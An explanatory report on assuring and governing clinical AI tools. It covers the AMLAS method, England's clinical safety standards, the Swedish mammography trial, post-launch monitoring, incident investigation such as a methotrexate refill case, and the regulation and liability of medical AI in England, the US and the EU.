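AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for building the part of a safety case that concerns a machine-learning model. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes the method, which is intended for industries including health care, car making and manufacturing. Developers begin with the safety requirements of the whole system and work through six stages, going back to earlier ones when necessary. The examples in the table apply the stages to the invented sepsis alert.

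| Stage | What the developer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decides which of the system's safety requirements depend on the model | The model must flag sepsis early enough to treat, but it cannot get a nurse to the bedside |
| 2. Requirements | Turns these into measurable targets for performance and robustness | Catch 60% of cases, and cope with a missing blood count |
| 3. Data | Sets standards for data that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Include enough patients who have just had surgery |
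| 4. Learning | Trains the model and logs the main decisions | Record why catching more cases justified more false alerts |
| 5. Verification | Tests every requirement on data that the development team has not seen | Measure sensitivity separately for patients without a blood count |
| 6. Deployment | Connects the model to the working system and checks that it still meets its targets | Repeat the tests on the hospital's live data |

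Each stage produces evidence and a section of the argument, for which AMLAS supplies a template. This takes considerable work. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies the method to a car's emergency braking system for pedestrians, reports 34 pieces of safety evidence for the full process.

AMLAS does not suit every kind of AI. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes that it covers offline supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples before anyone uses it. It also notes that AMLAS safety requirements always concern performance and robustness. A sepsis model trained on old records fits. An advice tool built on a general language model fits less well, because the company selling it often did not train the model and may be unable to inspect the training data, as needed for the third stage.

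### What the NHS evaluation found

NHS Digital, then the health service's national technology body, worked with York to find out whether AMLAS would suit health care. In *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*, Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022) compared AMLAS with two manufacturers' existing practice. One company's tool helps radiologists read mammograms, and the other's predicts which patients are most likely to need unplanned care. The researchers held three one-hour online workshops with each company. Several of the researchers worked for health technology firms. The companies described how they already worked but did not take a product through all six stages of AMLAS, so the review is better evidence about whether AMLAS is practical than about whether it makes tools safer.

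Both companies thought they could follow the method, and they already did much of what it requires, such as testing models on data they had not used for training. Their main gap was treating good performance figures as evidence of safety without linking them to specific hazards in patients' care. For example, the company predicting unplanned care wanted an AUC above 0.80 and no missed cases of extreme events such as death, but an AUC cannot show whether the tool missed any of those cases.

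Laher and colleagues also found problems with AMLAS itself. It did not specify where clinicians should take part, although they are most likely to notice risks such as automation bias. Workshop participants did not agree on whether drift fitted under any of its four data standards. One company found it "tricky" to keep verification data from its developers, because extra data were hard to obtain. AMLAS also gave the hospital no explicit role in deployment and had no stages after deployment.

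The review nevertheless found AMLAS appropriate for health care if developers also had guidance specific to health care. NHS Digital later published that guidance as *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*. For the invented sepsis alert, AMLAS would produce good evidence for the model claim and some for the data claim, but very little about staff response or capacity.

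York researchers have since extended the argument beyond the model with an eight-stage method called SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments). According to the Lloyd's Register Foundation, SACE sits above AMLAS and covers the whole system in its environment. Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025) argue in *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* that a safety case also needs evidence about how people, tasks, staffing and technology interact.

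Preston and colleagues reviewed 22 projects from York's programme, seven of them in health and social care, and found that only one used a method for studying the wider work system. In that project, researchers adapting an AI tool from Copenhagen for the Welsh Ambulance Service used SEIPS, observations and interviews to work out what safe use would require. Some other projects assumed that a tool was "human-centred" simply because it affected people. Similar research at the invented hospital would probably have revealed the morning rush of alerts. But Preston and colleagues describe their work as the start of a framework, so hospitals do not yet have a finished method from York for this part of the case.

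### England's two clinical safety standards

England has separate clinical safety standards for manufacturers of health IT systems (DCB0129) and for the hospitals, general practices and care providers that deploy them (DCB0160). Both require the organisation to keep a hazard log, write a safety case and appoint a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered health or care professional. The manufacturer gives its hazard log and safety case to the hospital, which then writes its own to cover how it has set up the product and how staff will use it. For the sepsis alert, the manufacturer could supply much of the evidence about the model, but only the hospital could show that a nurse would be free at 8 a.m.

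The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates patient safety in England, described a case that shows why the hospital's part matters. A hospital took prescribing software set up for adults and adapted it for children without clearly understanding the hazards this created. A four-year-old girl then received ten times the intended dose of a blood-thinning drug on five occasions, and a later scan showed a new bleed in her brain.

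NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* gives the current versions as DCB0129 version 4.2 and DCB0160 version 3.2, both from 2018, and acknowledges that they do not adequately address the risks of AI, including AI scribes. NHS England ran a public consultation on both standards from 29 June to 11 September 2026, asking whether the guidance should extend to AI and whether lower-risk products should have fewer requirements.

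The standards are called mandatory, and the NHS Standard Contract requires them, but the law still only obliges health and care bodies to "have regard to" them. Parliament has since created a stronger duty, to comply, and extended it to IT suppliers. NHS England expects to use these powers when it revises the standards.

The standards are especially important for tools that medical device law does not cover. Britain's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, has confirmed that it does not regulate AI scribes as medical devices if they are intended only to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review, as the health technology news site HTN reports in *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*.

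### Who checks the safety cases

In May 2026, HSSIB's *Electronic prescribing and medicines administration* reported on the software that hospitals use to prescribe medicines and record doses. It found no national oversight or enforcement of manufacturers' or health care providers' compliance with the standards. To join an NHS purchasing list, manufacturers declare that they meet DCB0129, but the organisation that runs the list does not check their declarations. Yet the investigators found that people assumed a listed product was good or safe.

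NHS England receives no information on whether hospitals comply with the standards, and nobody takes action if they do not. Some of its staff thought checking was the job of the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects health services. The CQC told HSSIB that it does not enforce the standards. It might confirm that a safety case exists, but would be unlikely to assess one because of the technical skills required.

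This leaves hospitals to check the manufacturers' work, and some lack the staff and expertise to do so. Some suppliers refused to share documents before the hospital had signed a contract. Others sent only a short note about an upgrade, with no updated safety case. Several said responsibility for safety passed to the hospital once it changed the software's settings. In civil aviation, by contrast, the manufacturer must approve any change to safety-critical software.

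HSSIB recommended outside checks on compliance and asked the CQC to consider DCB0160 in its assessments. It did not examine how hospitals buy AI tools, but said its findings may apply to other digital health technologies. A sepsis alert comes under the same two standards, so the gap in oversight probably affects it too.

### From old records to live patients

A hospital can gather evidence in an order that exposes few patients to a tool until it knows more about the risks.

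| Test | What happens | What it can show about the sepsis alert | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local validation | Analysts run the model on past patients | How many cases it catches at a given threshold | Whether it works on live data |
| Silent running | The tool scores current patients, but staff do not see the results | How many alerts there would be, and when | How staff would respond |
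| Small live use | One or two wards receive the alerts | How quickly nurses respond and what other work they delay | Whether patients do better |
| Trial of the whole pathway | Some patients, clinicians or wards, chosen at random, have the tool and others do not | Whether treatment and health improve | Whether the result would hold with a new model or fewer staff |

Local validation takes few resources, but its results are often less precise than they look. If the hospital has records of 100 sepsis cases and the model catches 60 of them, its true sensitivity could plausibly be from 50% to 69%. With 25 cases, the range would be about twice as wide. The mammography company in Laher and colleagues' review runs its model on data from each new site and recalibrates it if necessary. This is sensible, but the company should then test the recalibrated model on cases it did not use for recalibration.

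Silent running would have revealed the morning rush at the invented hospital before it delayed anyone's care. It is also the last chance to measure the model's accuracy before its alerts start to change treatment, and therefore the outcomes used to judge the model. But a hidden alert may correctly identify a patient whom nobody is treating. The hospital should decide in advance whether anyone will look at the alerts as they arrive, because if staff act on them, the tool is no longer running silently.

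Live use on one or two wards tests the claims about staff response and capacity, but it can't show that serious harm is rare. If 150 alerts caused no harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 2%. Only a much larger comparison can show whether patients benefit, and even the Kenyan trial was too small to detect a modest effect.

### The Swedish mammography trial

Gommers and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report results for about 106,000 women in a Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening. The investigators had randomly assigned the women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms.

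In the standard workflow, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. In the AI workflow, software first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and the software's marks on suspicious areas, and they decided which women to call back. The trial therefore tested triage, marking and human judgement together. It did not test software reading mammograms alone, or software replacing the second reader for every woman, which was the use the company in the NHS review intended.

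| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The AI workflow found more cancers without raising more false alarms, and interim results had shown that it cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Cancers diagnosed between screenings, which include those that screening missed and tend to be more dangerous, were 12% less common with AI. That difference was not statistically significant, and the true effect could plausibly lie between a 35% reduction and an 18% increase. The result still met the trial's main aim of ruling out an increase of 20% or more.

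Most of the rise from 73.8% to 80.5% came from finding more cancers at screening. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer diagnosed between screenings. If the number diagnosed between screenings had stayed at 93, the AI group's share found at screening would still have risen to 78.4% (338 of 431). Some of the women with these additional cancers will have benefited from earlier treatment, but others may have had slow-growing cancers that would never have harmed them. The trial has not yet followed them for long enough to tell the two apart, nor has it shown that fewer women die when AI is used in screening.

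Even so, this is much stronger evidence than an accuracy test on stored images, because it includes how the radiologists responded and which cancers appeared later. A screening service that already uses two readers could reasonably adopt the same workflow after validating it locally. A service with one reader per mammogram would save less work and could not assume the same results.

### Paperwork, one-sided evidence and slow trials

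Critics say that writing a safety case can become form-filling, and HSSIB's interviews support this criticism. Manufacturers said that hospitals sometimes took a "checklist type approach" to the standards, which could falsely reassure the hospitals. Some staff thought that following the risk management process was enough to keep patients safe. An assessor with a checklist would have approved the sepsis alert because its safety case included a capacity calculation. To find the mistake, she would have had to ask when the alerts arrived.

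Supporters can reply that the safety case at least put the false assumption in writing, where a reader could challenge it. That is a good defence if the hospital has such a reader, but HSSIB found that clinical safety officers may not have enough time and resources. All 11 focus groups that NHS England held in 2025 wanted to keep the standards mandatory, but the participants were mostly people who work with those standards. Neither those groups nor the AMLAS workshops measured whether safety cases reduce harm to patients.

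A safety case also begins with its conclusion, which tempts the author to look only for supporting evidence. The manufacturer of the Therac-25 made this mistake after the Ontario overdose. A hospital can guard against this by writing down in advance what result would make it abandon each claim, and by asking someone outside the project to look for that result. For the sepsis alert, the rule might be to stop if nurses check fewer than 90% of alerts on time in any two-hour period, because a daily average could hide a bad morning. The fifth stage of AMLAS includes a similar protection by testing the model on data its developers have never seen, so they cannot adjust the model to suit the test.

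Trials have a different weakness, since the tool may have changed by the time they finish. The Swedish investigators began enrolling women in 2021 and published the full results in January 2026. HTN reports that the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which advised the British government, also concluded that current rules suit products that stay the same, whereas AI products may change quickly and perform differently in different places.

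A hospital does not have to repeat a trial after every update. It can keep the model fixed between planned updates, as the mammography company in the NHS review did, and run each new version silently beside the old one. If the new sepsis model produced 30 alerts a day instead of 24, the hospital would have to recalculate capacity, and it should also examine the patients whom only one version flagged. A new trial is worth running when an update changes who does the work or what staff see. Relying on the old trial still carries some risk, because a model with the same accuracy can make different mistakes, which clinicians may be worse at catching.

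The commission proposes staged authorisation, in which hospitals that can show they are ready use a tool early, with extra safeguards, while they gather evidence for full approval. On 6 October 2026 the government accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). Staged authorisation would produce evidence sooner, and from ordinary care, but the first patients would face more of the uncertainty. The commission also wants hospitals to assess their own readiness with shared assessment tools. Unless someone outside the hospital checks the results, this would repeat the weakness HSSIB found in prescribing software.

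## Monitoring, investigation and responsibility after a tool goes live

A hospital approves a tool for a particular software version, mix of patients and number of staff, and all of these can change within months. The hospital therefore has to keep checking after launch whether the tool's safety case still holds. It also has to decide in advance which results would lead it to restrict the tool to certain patients, return to an earlier version (a rollback) or withdraw the tool. If a patient is harmed, someone must find out why, and someone may have to pay compensation.

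### What to watch and when to act

Sebin and Karaman Sebin suggest triggers for action at each stage of their pathway. The table adapts these triggers, layer by layer, to the invented sepsis alert.

| Layer | What to watch | Trigger for action | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Missing blood results, or changes in how the laboratory measures them | A shift that nobody can explain | Suspend the alert until someone has found the cause and retested the model |
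| Model | Accuracy in each group of patients, and how often patients differ from those in the original tests | Accuracy below the agreed limit in any group, or a drop after an update | Restrict the alert to groups in which it still works, or roll back |
| Interface and clinician | How often nurses act on wrong alerts or override right ones, and how long checks take | Unsafe reliance, or more work than the ward can manage | Redesign the alert, then test it again on one ward |
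| Organisation | Waiting times, extra tests and differences in access between groups | Longer waits for other urgent patients | Raise the threshold or add staff, and roll back if neither works |
| Patient | Harm and near misses per 1,000 alerts, system failures and privacy breaches | One very serious event, or a lesser one that recurs | Contain the problem at once, and withdraw the alert if nobody can correct it |

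The hospital should also check whether the manufacturer or regulator has issued a recall or warning for the version it uses.

Chance variation makes the limits hard to set. The sepsis alert goes off 24 times a day, and the hospital expects one alert in five to be right. That is about 34 of the 168 alerts in a week, but chance alone could easily make it anywhere from 24 to 43. Suppose the true share falls to 15%. If the hospital acts when fewer than 24 alerts in a week are right, it will detect the fall in only about a third of weeks, but if it counts over four weeks and acts when fewer than 115 of the 672 alerts are right, it will detect the fall more than nine times in ten. While the true share is still one in five, either rule would raise a false alarm in roughly one check in forty.

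The longer period gives a more reliable answer, but patients may spend three extra weeks with a worse alert. A hospital could use both rules. It should review a death or serious injury immediately, without waiting for a trend, and repeat its checks after any important change to the software, the data or the way staff work.

The right response to a failing sepsis alert depends on the cause. If the alert fails only in one group, such as patients who have just had surgery, it makes sense to stop using it for that group. If the problem began with an update, the hospital can go back to the old version, provided the supplier still offers it. If nobody knows the cause, switching the alert off may be safest, but cases could be missed if nurses have stopped screening for sepsis themselves. The hospital therefore needs to write a plan for working without the tool before it goes live.

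In September 2025 the US regulator, the FDA, asked the public for practical ways to measure how AI devices perform in use and what should trigger a reassessment, according to Mondaq's *FDA seeks input on real-world performance of AI-enabled medical devices*.

### What incident reports and recalls show

Reports from the United States confirm that patients have come to harm in events involving AI devices. Lyell and colleagues (2023) examined 266 reports to the FDA about devices that use machine learning. According to Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 16% of the reports (about 43) described actual harm, 9% (about 24) described consequences for the delivery of care, and 4% (about 11) described near misses. The study is too old to provide much evidence about the language models that many clinicians now use.

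Lyell and colleagues also separated problems with the device from problems with its use. Software measuring a tumour wrongly is a device problem, while a radiologist opening the wrong patient's result is a use problem. The distinction helps to show who should fix the problem, but some events fall into both categories. For example, a radiologist might open the wrong result because the screen shows two patients' names close together.

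In a 2026 study, Ren and colleagues found that 43 of 903 FDA-authorised AI devices (4.8%) had been recalled. Li and colleagues found in the same year that 44.9% of the radiology AI devices they studied had at least one software update after approval. They also found links between injuries or other adverse events, recalls and software defects. But records often don't show which software version was in use when an event occurred, so an investigator may not know whether an injury happened before or after a repair.

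These figures are not rates of harm, because reports cover only the events that somebody noticed and chose to report, and nobody knows how many times clinicians used the devices. The table uses two invented tools to show how misleading such figures can be.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of harm | 20 | 5 |
| Share of harmful events that staff report | 50% | 10% |
| Harmful events | 40 | 50 |
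| Times used | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmful events per 10,000 uses | 4 | 50 |

Tool B is more than twelve times as dangerous per use as Tool A, but a regulator who had only the first row would investigate Tool A because it has four times as many reports.

The 16% figure is a share of reports, so it would fall if staff began to report more minor problems, even if just as many patients were harmed. The 4.8% figure is a share of products, so a scanner recall counts the same whether the scanner is used in ten hospitals or a thousand. A manufacturer may also recall a device before it has hurt anyone, and older devices have had more time to be recalled. A device with no recalls may be safe, or it may be new, rarely used or poorly monitored.

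Even a complete count of incidents would leave their cause uncertain, because reports rarely separate the AI's effect from those of the scanner, data transfer or the user's actions, and some patients would have been harmed without the tool. The figures may also entirely omit software that is not legally a medical device.

To improve reports, Sebin and Karaman Sebin recommend recording the product and version, the input, the output, what the user did next and how badly the patient was affected. They also recommend reporting how many times staff used the tool, where possible. Counting uses would be easy for the sepsis alert, because the software already logs every alert, but harder for a chatbot that doctors consult on their own phones.

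### Investigating a methotrexate refill

Surgeons have long held morbidity and mortality conferences, where they review a death or complication to learn from it without looking for someone to punish. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) adapts these conferences to clinical AI and illustrates the approach with five invented patient cases given to commercial language models.

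One case concerns methotrexate, a drug that people with rheumatoid arthritis usually take once a week. Taking the same dose every day can be fatal. A 54-year-old woman visits a new primary care doctor and asks for a refill. Her old records show the dose, 10 mg, but not how often she takes it, and her pill bottle is labeled "daily." The doctor enters all this into an AI tool, which recommends a refill of 10 mg daily and routine monitoring.

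The review has five steps. First, somebody notices the problem, in this case the doctor. She then fills in a short form covering what she asked, what the AI recommended, what a safe answer would have been, what she did and what harm could have followed. She doesn't need technical knowledge to do this.

Next, the hospital preserves the evidence, including the exact prompt, the output, the model version and any logs. It needs to act quickly because the supplier may update the model, and even the same version may give a different answer to the same prompt. If the logs are missing, the review can still go ahead, but the hospital should fix its logging.

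A panel of clinicians, informatics specialists, safety staff and, here, a pharmacist then reconstructs the event. It classifies what happened under four headings:

| Heading | Meaning | Methotrexate case |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The condition that exposed the weakness | The records gave no frequency, and the bottle said "daily" |
| Mechanism | How the AI or the workflow created the risk | The AI accepted the label and missed a well-known hazard |
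| Clinical pathway | How this affected care | The doctor received a recommendation that could have poisoned the patient |
| Corrective action | What should change | A fixed software rule to check the frequency, and a pharmacist's review of risky refills |

Finally, the hospital gives each corrective action an owner and a deadline, and checks later that it has worked.

The proposed software rule is a good choice. The researchers had already instructed the model to list any missing information that affected its recommendation, but it had not done so. Another instruction could fail the same way, whereas a fixed rule would flag daily methotrexate whenever the record included the frequency.

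The corrective actions do not directly address the label, though. The patient may already be taking the drug every day, so someone should ask her before the panel meets. Whoever supplied the bottle also needs to know, because other patients could have the same wrong label. An investigator who started with the AI could easily miss this, since the error occurred before anyone consulted the tool.

Two reviewers applied the four headings to all five cases and agreed on all 20 classifications. This is weak evidence that the method is reliable, because the reviewers' initials match those of two of the paper's authors. Also, the main fault in every case was a wrong or incomplete answer from the AI. None resembled the invented 2 a.m. alert, where the AI was right but the hospital sent its warning to the wrong nurse. Reviewers would probably find such events harder to classify.

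Mui and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested the method prospectively and that staff will report only events in which they recognise that AI played a part. In the United States, the law may keep the review's documents confidential, which encourages people to speak openly. A hospital that relies on this protection still needs another way to tell patients what happened to them.

### Learning across hospitals

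One clinic can correct its own methotrexate refills, but the same tool may be giving the same advice elsewhere. *Systemic AI Safety* (Macrae, 2026) sets out four challenges health systems face in learning from such events. The table's last column applies them to the methotrexate case.

| Challenge | Main question | In the methotrexate case |
|---|---|---|
| Identification and detection | How will anyone know that AI has contributed to harm? | If the patient falls ill a month later, the hospital treating her may never learn that AI was involved |
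| Collaboration and information | Who has the necessary data, and how will they share it? | The clinic has the prompt, the developer knows the model version and the pharmacy has the dispensing record |
| Explanation and investigation | What methods and expertise will explain the event? | The team needs to understand drugs, software and how a busy clinic handles refills |
| Accountability and improvement | Who must act, and who checks that they have done so? | The clinic can add a rule for its own patients, but the supplier may have to add it for everyone else |

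Under each challenge, Macrae lists three more detailed questions, such as who decides when a risk indicator has crossed its threshold. He doesn't answer them, so the framework is most useful for finding jobs that nobody has taken on. A health service could work through all the questions and still have no one with the power to make a supplier hand over its logs.

Shared reporting helps detect rare errors. If a dangerous refill recommendation occurs once in 20,000 refills, a clinic that handles 2,000 a year will see one about every ten years and will probably treat it as a one-off. A hundred such clinics would together see about ten a year. In August 2026 ECRI, an American patient safety organisation, opened its reporting network to AI errors (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, also encourages them to submit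 anonymised reports of near misses and unsafe AI recommendations through existing confidential channels, according to National Law Review. Both schemes could reveal patterns, but voluntary reports can't be used to calculate an error rate unless hospitals also count how often they use each tool.

In England, HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* announces an investigation into how AI scribes have contributed, or could contribute, to harm in acute hospitals for adults, and how people understand who is accountable for the safety of these tools. HSSIB found that hospitals were adopting scribes faster than understanding of the risks was developing, and that national work had concentrated more on efficiency than on safety. It also saw signs that staff do not yet have dependable ways to recognise and report AI incidents, so a small number of reports about scribes would be weak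 evidence that they are safe.

The investigators will use a method of analysis designed for AI systems in general and expect to publish their report in summer 2027. Until then, hospitals will have to rely on their own audits.

### Who regulates the product and who regulates its use

A regulator can check that a tool works as its manufacturer intended, but someone else usually has to check that a hospital has enough trained staff to use it safely. The division of these responsibilities varies from place to place.

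| Place | The product | Its use in a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| England | The MHRA, if the tool counts as a medical device | Hospitals themselves, under clinical safety standards that nobody routinely enforces |
| United States | The FDA, if the tool counts as a medical device | Largely hospitals themselves, with voluntary certification from the Joint Commission |
| European Union | Medical device law now, with the AI Act's high-risk rules added in August 2028 | Hospitals' duties for high-risk tools under the AI Act, also from August 2028 |

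Britain has the most developed plans for joining the two. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare published its recommendations on 10 September 2026, after hearing from more than 12,000 people. Besides staged authorisation, it recommends continuous monitoring of AI devices for as long as they are in use. The public would be able to search for a device's safety information, including adverse incidents, and the MHRA would gain stronger enforcement powers (MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026)).

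The commission also wants more regular performance reports from manufacturers and a better Yellow Card scheme, through which people in the UK report problems with medicines and devices. It recommends fines for manufacturers that break the law. According to HTN, contracts would state which risks the manufacturer and the hospital must each control, so that frontline staff do not carry the whole burden. Some software in the lowest risk class, which manufacturers now register themselves, might need outside scrutiny before use.

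The government has since accepted the recommendations, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI*, but this does not in itself put them into force. Jennifer Dixon of the Health Foundation, which did research for the commission, thinks the real test will be whether the NHS has the capacity and skills to monitor AI at the scale required. Contracts can help with monitoring only if hospitals have staff who read them and check the supplier's figures.

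US regulation is less settled. A 2016 law excludes some decision support software from the definition of a medical device, as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its approach further. It now generally won't enforce device rules on a tool that gives a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other conditions for exclusion, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). A developer may therefore be able to sell such a tool without device approval, which leaves more of the checking to hospitals.

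In August the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which produces text or images. The agency would judge risk by what the software does, from supplying information to acting by itself, and by what could happen if someone relied on a wrong output. It also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA's paper does not explain how much evidence each level of risk would require.

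That exchange would be reasonable for a tool whose mistakes quickly become obvious, but riskier for one that could miss cancers, because monitoring might take years to reveal the problem. Monitoring is also harder when a device runs on another company's general-purpose model. The FDA would hold the device's manufacturer responsible for evaluating the finished product, and it asked how manufacturers could detect and respond to changes in the underlying model.

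The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes itself as a basis for discussion only, with no change of policy. Comments on the paper closed on 19 October. Formal rules may be years away, since the FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and its main guidance followed several years later.

The Joint Commission's voluntary AI certification is for hospitals rather than products. Its standards include governance, data management, reducing risk and bias, and monitoring performance (Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*). Certification could reassure a patient that a hospital has a process for testing its sepsis alert, but not that the alert works. The hospitals that most need outside scrutiny may also be the least likely to volunteer.

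In the EU, most AI medical devices will have to satisfy both medical device law and the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that the AI Act treats a device as high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it. Industry groups wanted a single set of rules. Legislators refused, but they postponed the high-risk rules for medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. The delay also covers human oversight duties, including the hospital's duty to assign oversight to qualified people.

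The final law, published on 24 July 2026, lets companies keep selling a type of device that was lawfully on the market before the deadline without meeting the new requirements, provided they do not significantly change its design (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026)). This spares them from redoing the paperwork for products already in use, but it could also give a manufacturer that discovers a safer design a reason to delay introducing it. The rules may change again before 2028, because the European Commission has proposed making device law the main framework for medical AI.

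### The dispute over liability

Doctors, hospitals and developers all have reasons to want someone else to be legally responsible for paying compensation. In October 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest American physicians' group, published a brief that gives each of them distinct duties. The AMA argues that doctors cannot be expected to prevent AI from causing harm when they do not control how companies build a tool or how hospitals introduce it (Vaidya (2026), *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). The brief also targets indemnification clauses, which set out who covers whose losses under a contract (Bruce (2026), *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*).

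In November, the AMA went further and called for federal and state laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the doctor used it as intended. It wants organisations that require doctors to use a product to be responsible for any harmful errors the product causes. It also wants AI companies to carry enough insurance and disclose their products' limitations.

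*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a lawsuit that shows why doctors are worried. It followed a patient's death in Alabama and concerned software that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, however, sees courts moving towards holding companies responsible for what their AI systems do. One case cannot show whether courts across the country are moving that way.

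The AMA's proposed shield would depend heavily on what "as intended" means. In the methotrexate case, the AI was supposed to leave every safety-critical decision to the doctor. If she accepted the daily dose without checking it, the developer could argue that she had not used the tool as intended. A company could protect itself by telling doctors to verify every output, even if it advertised the tool as a way to save time. The shield would then fail in the cases it was meant for. A law could avoid this by taking into account whether doctors realistically had time for the required checks.

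Hospitals generally think developers should monitor how their products perform, since a hospital may not be able to inspect a model's workings for flaws. AdvaMed, the American device makers' association, wants the FDA to keep its present approach to evaluating generative AI and to avoid monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Neither hospitals nor developers can do the monitoring alone, because the developer can test the model and track its versions, but only the hospital can see whether the night shift has enough nurses to answer alerts.

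In June 2026 the Medical Protection Society, which supports doctors facing legal claims, warned that British doctors could become a "liability sink" for AI mistakes. Its examples were a tool that misses a lung tumour on an X-ray and one that recommends too much warfarin, a blood thinner. The society wants the law to treat AI tools as products under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, according to eWeek's *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors* (2026). The health department promised to review the proposal, and NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against English hospitals, is drafting guidelines.

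The change would matter because, under the 1987 Act, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. This might be fairly simple for the warfarin tool. It is harder for the missed tumour, because a tool that finds 95% of tumours will miss some even when it works as well as anyone could reasonably expect. One missed tumour would therefore not be enough to prove a defect.

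Clearer liability could make care safer if each party paid for the failures it was best able to prevent. The developer would be liable for a model that failed to account for missing information, the hospital for having no check on dangerous prescriptions, and the doctor for ignoring a clear warning. In practice, lawyers could spend years arguing over how much each party contributed to the harm. Shielding doctors from liability before deciding who would pay instead could leave patients without compensation. The AMA's insurance requirement would reduce that risk, and the UK commission recommends that patients have access to redress when their care falls below a reasonable standard.

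### Whether governance reduces harm

Committees, monitoring plans and reviews take staff away from other work, so they need to bring some benefit. The 2026 scoping review of 77 frameworks for governing AI in health care found that many lacked comprehensive ways to oversee tools and were hard to apply in practice. It called for studies of what governance achieves. Sebin and Karaman Sebin also say there is limited evidence that governance reduces harm to patients.

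Penda Health had far fewer unresolved red alerts after it introduced coaching and faster software, so managing a tool after launch can change what staff do. But the tool, AI Consult, did not clearly improve patients' recovery, so these results do not show that better management prevents harm.

Hospitals could easily misjudge their AI governance if they relied on the number of incident reports. Suppose a hospital has 100 AI errors a year and staff report 10% of them, producing 10 reports. A new safety programme then reduces the errors to 60 a year and persuades staff to report half of them, producing 30 reports. Errors have fallen by 40%, but a manager who looked only at the reports would think they had tripled.

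A stepped wedge trial, in which hospitals started the programme in a random order, would be a fairer test. Reviewers who did not know which hospitals had started would check a random sample of patient records for AI errors, so that changes in reporting could not distort the count. They would also need to measure the hours staff spent on the programme and the harm to patients, since catching more minor mistakes might not make patients safer. If a weekly committee prevented no more harm than a fixed software rule and one extra pharmacist, a hospital could spend its money on those instead.
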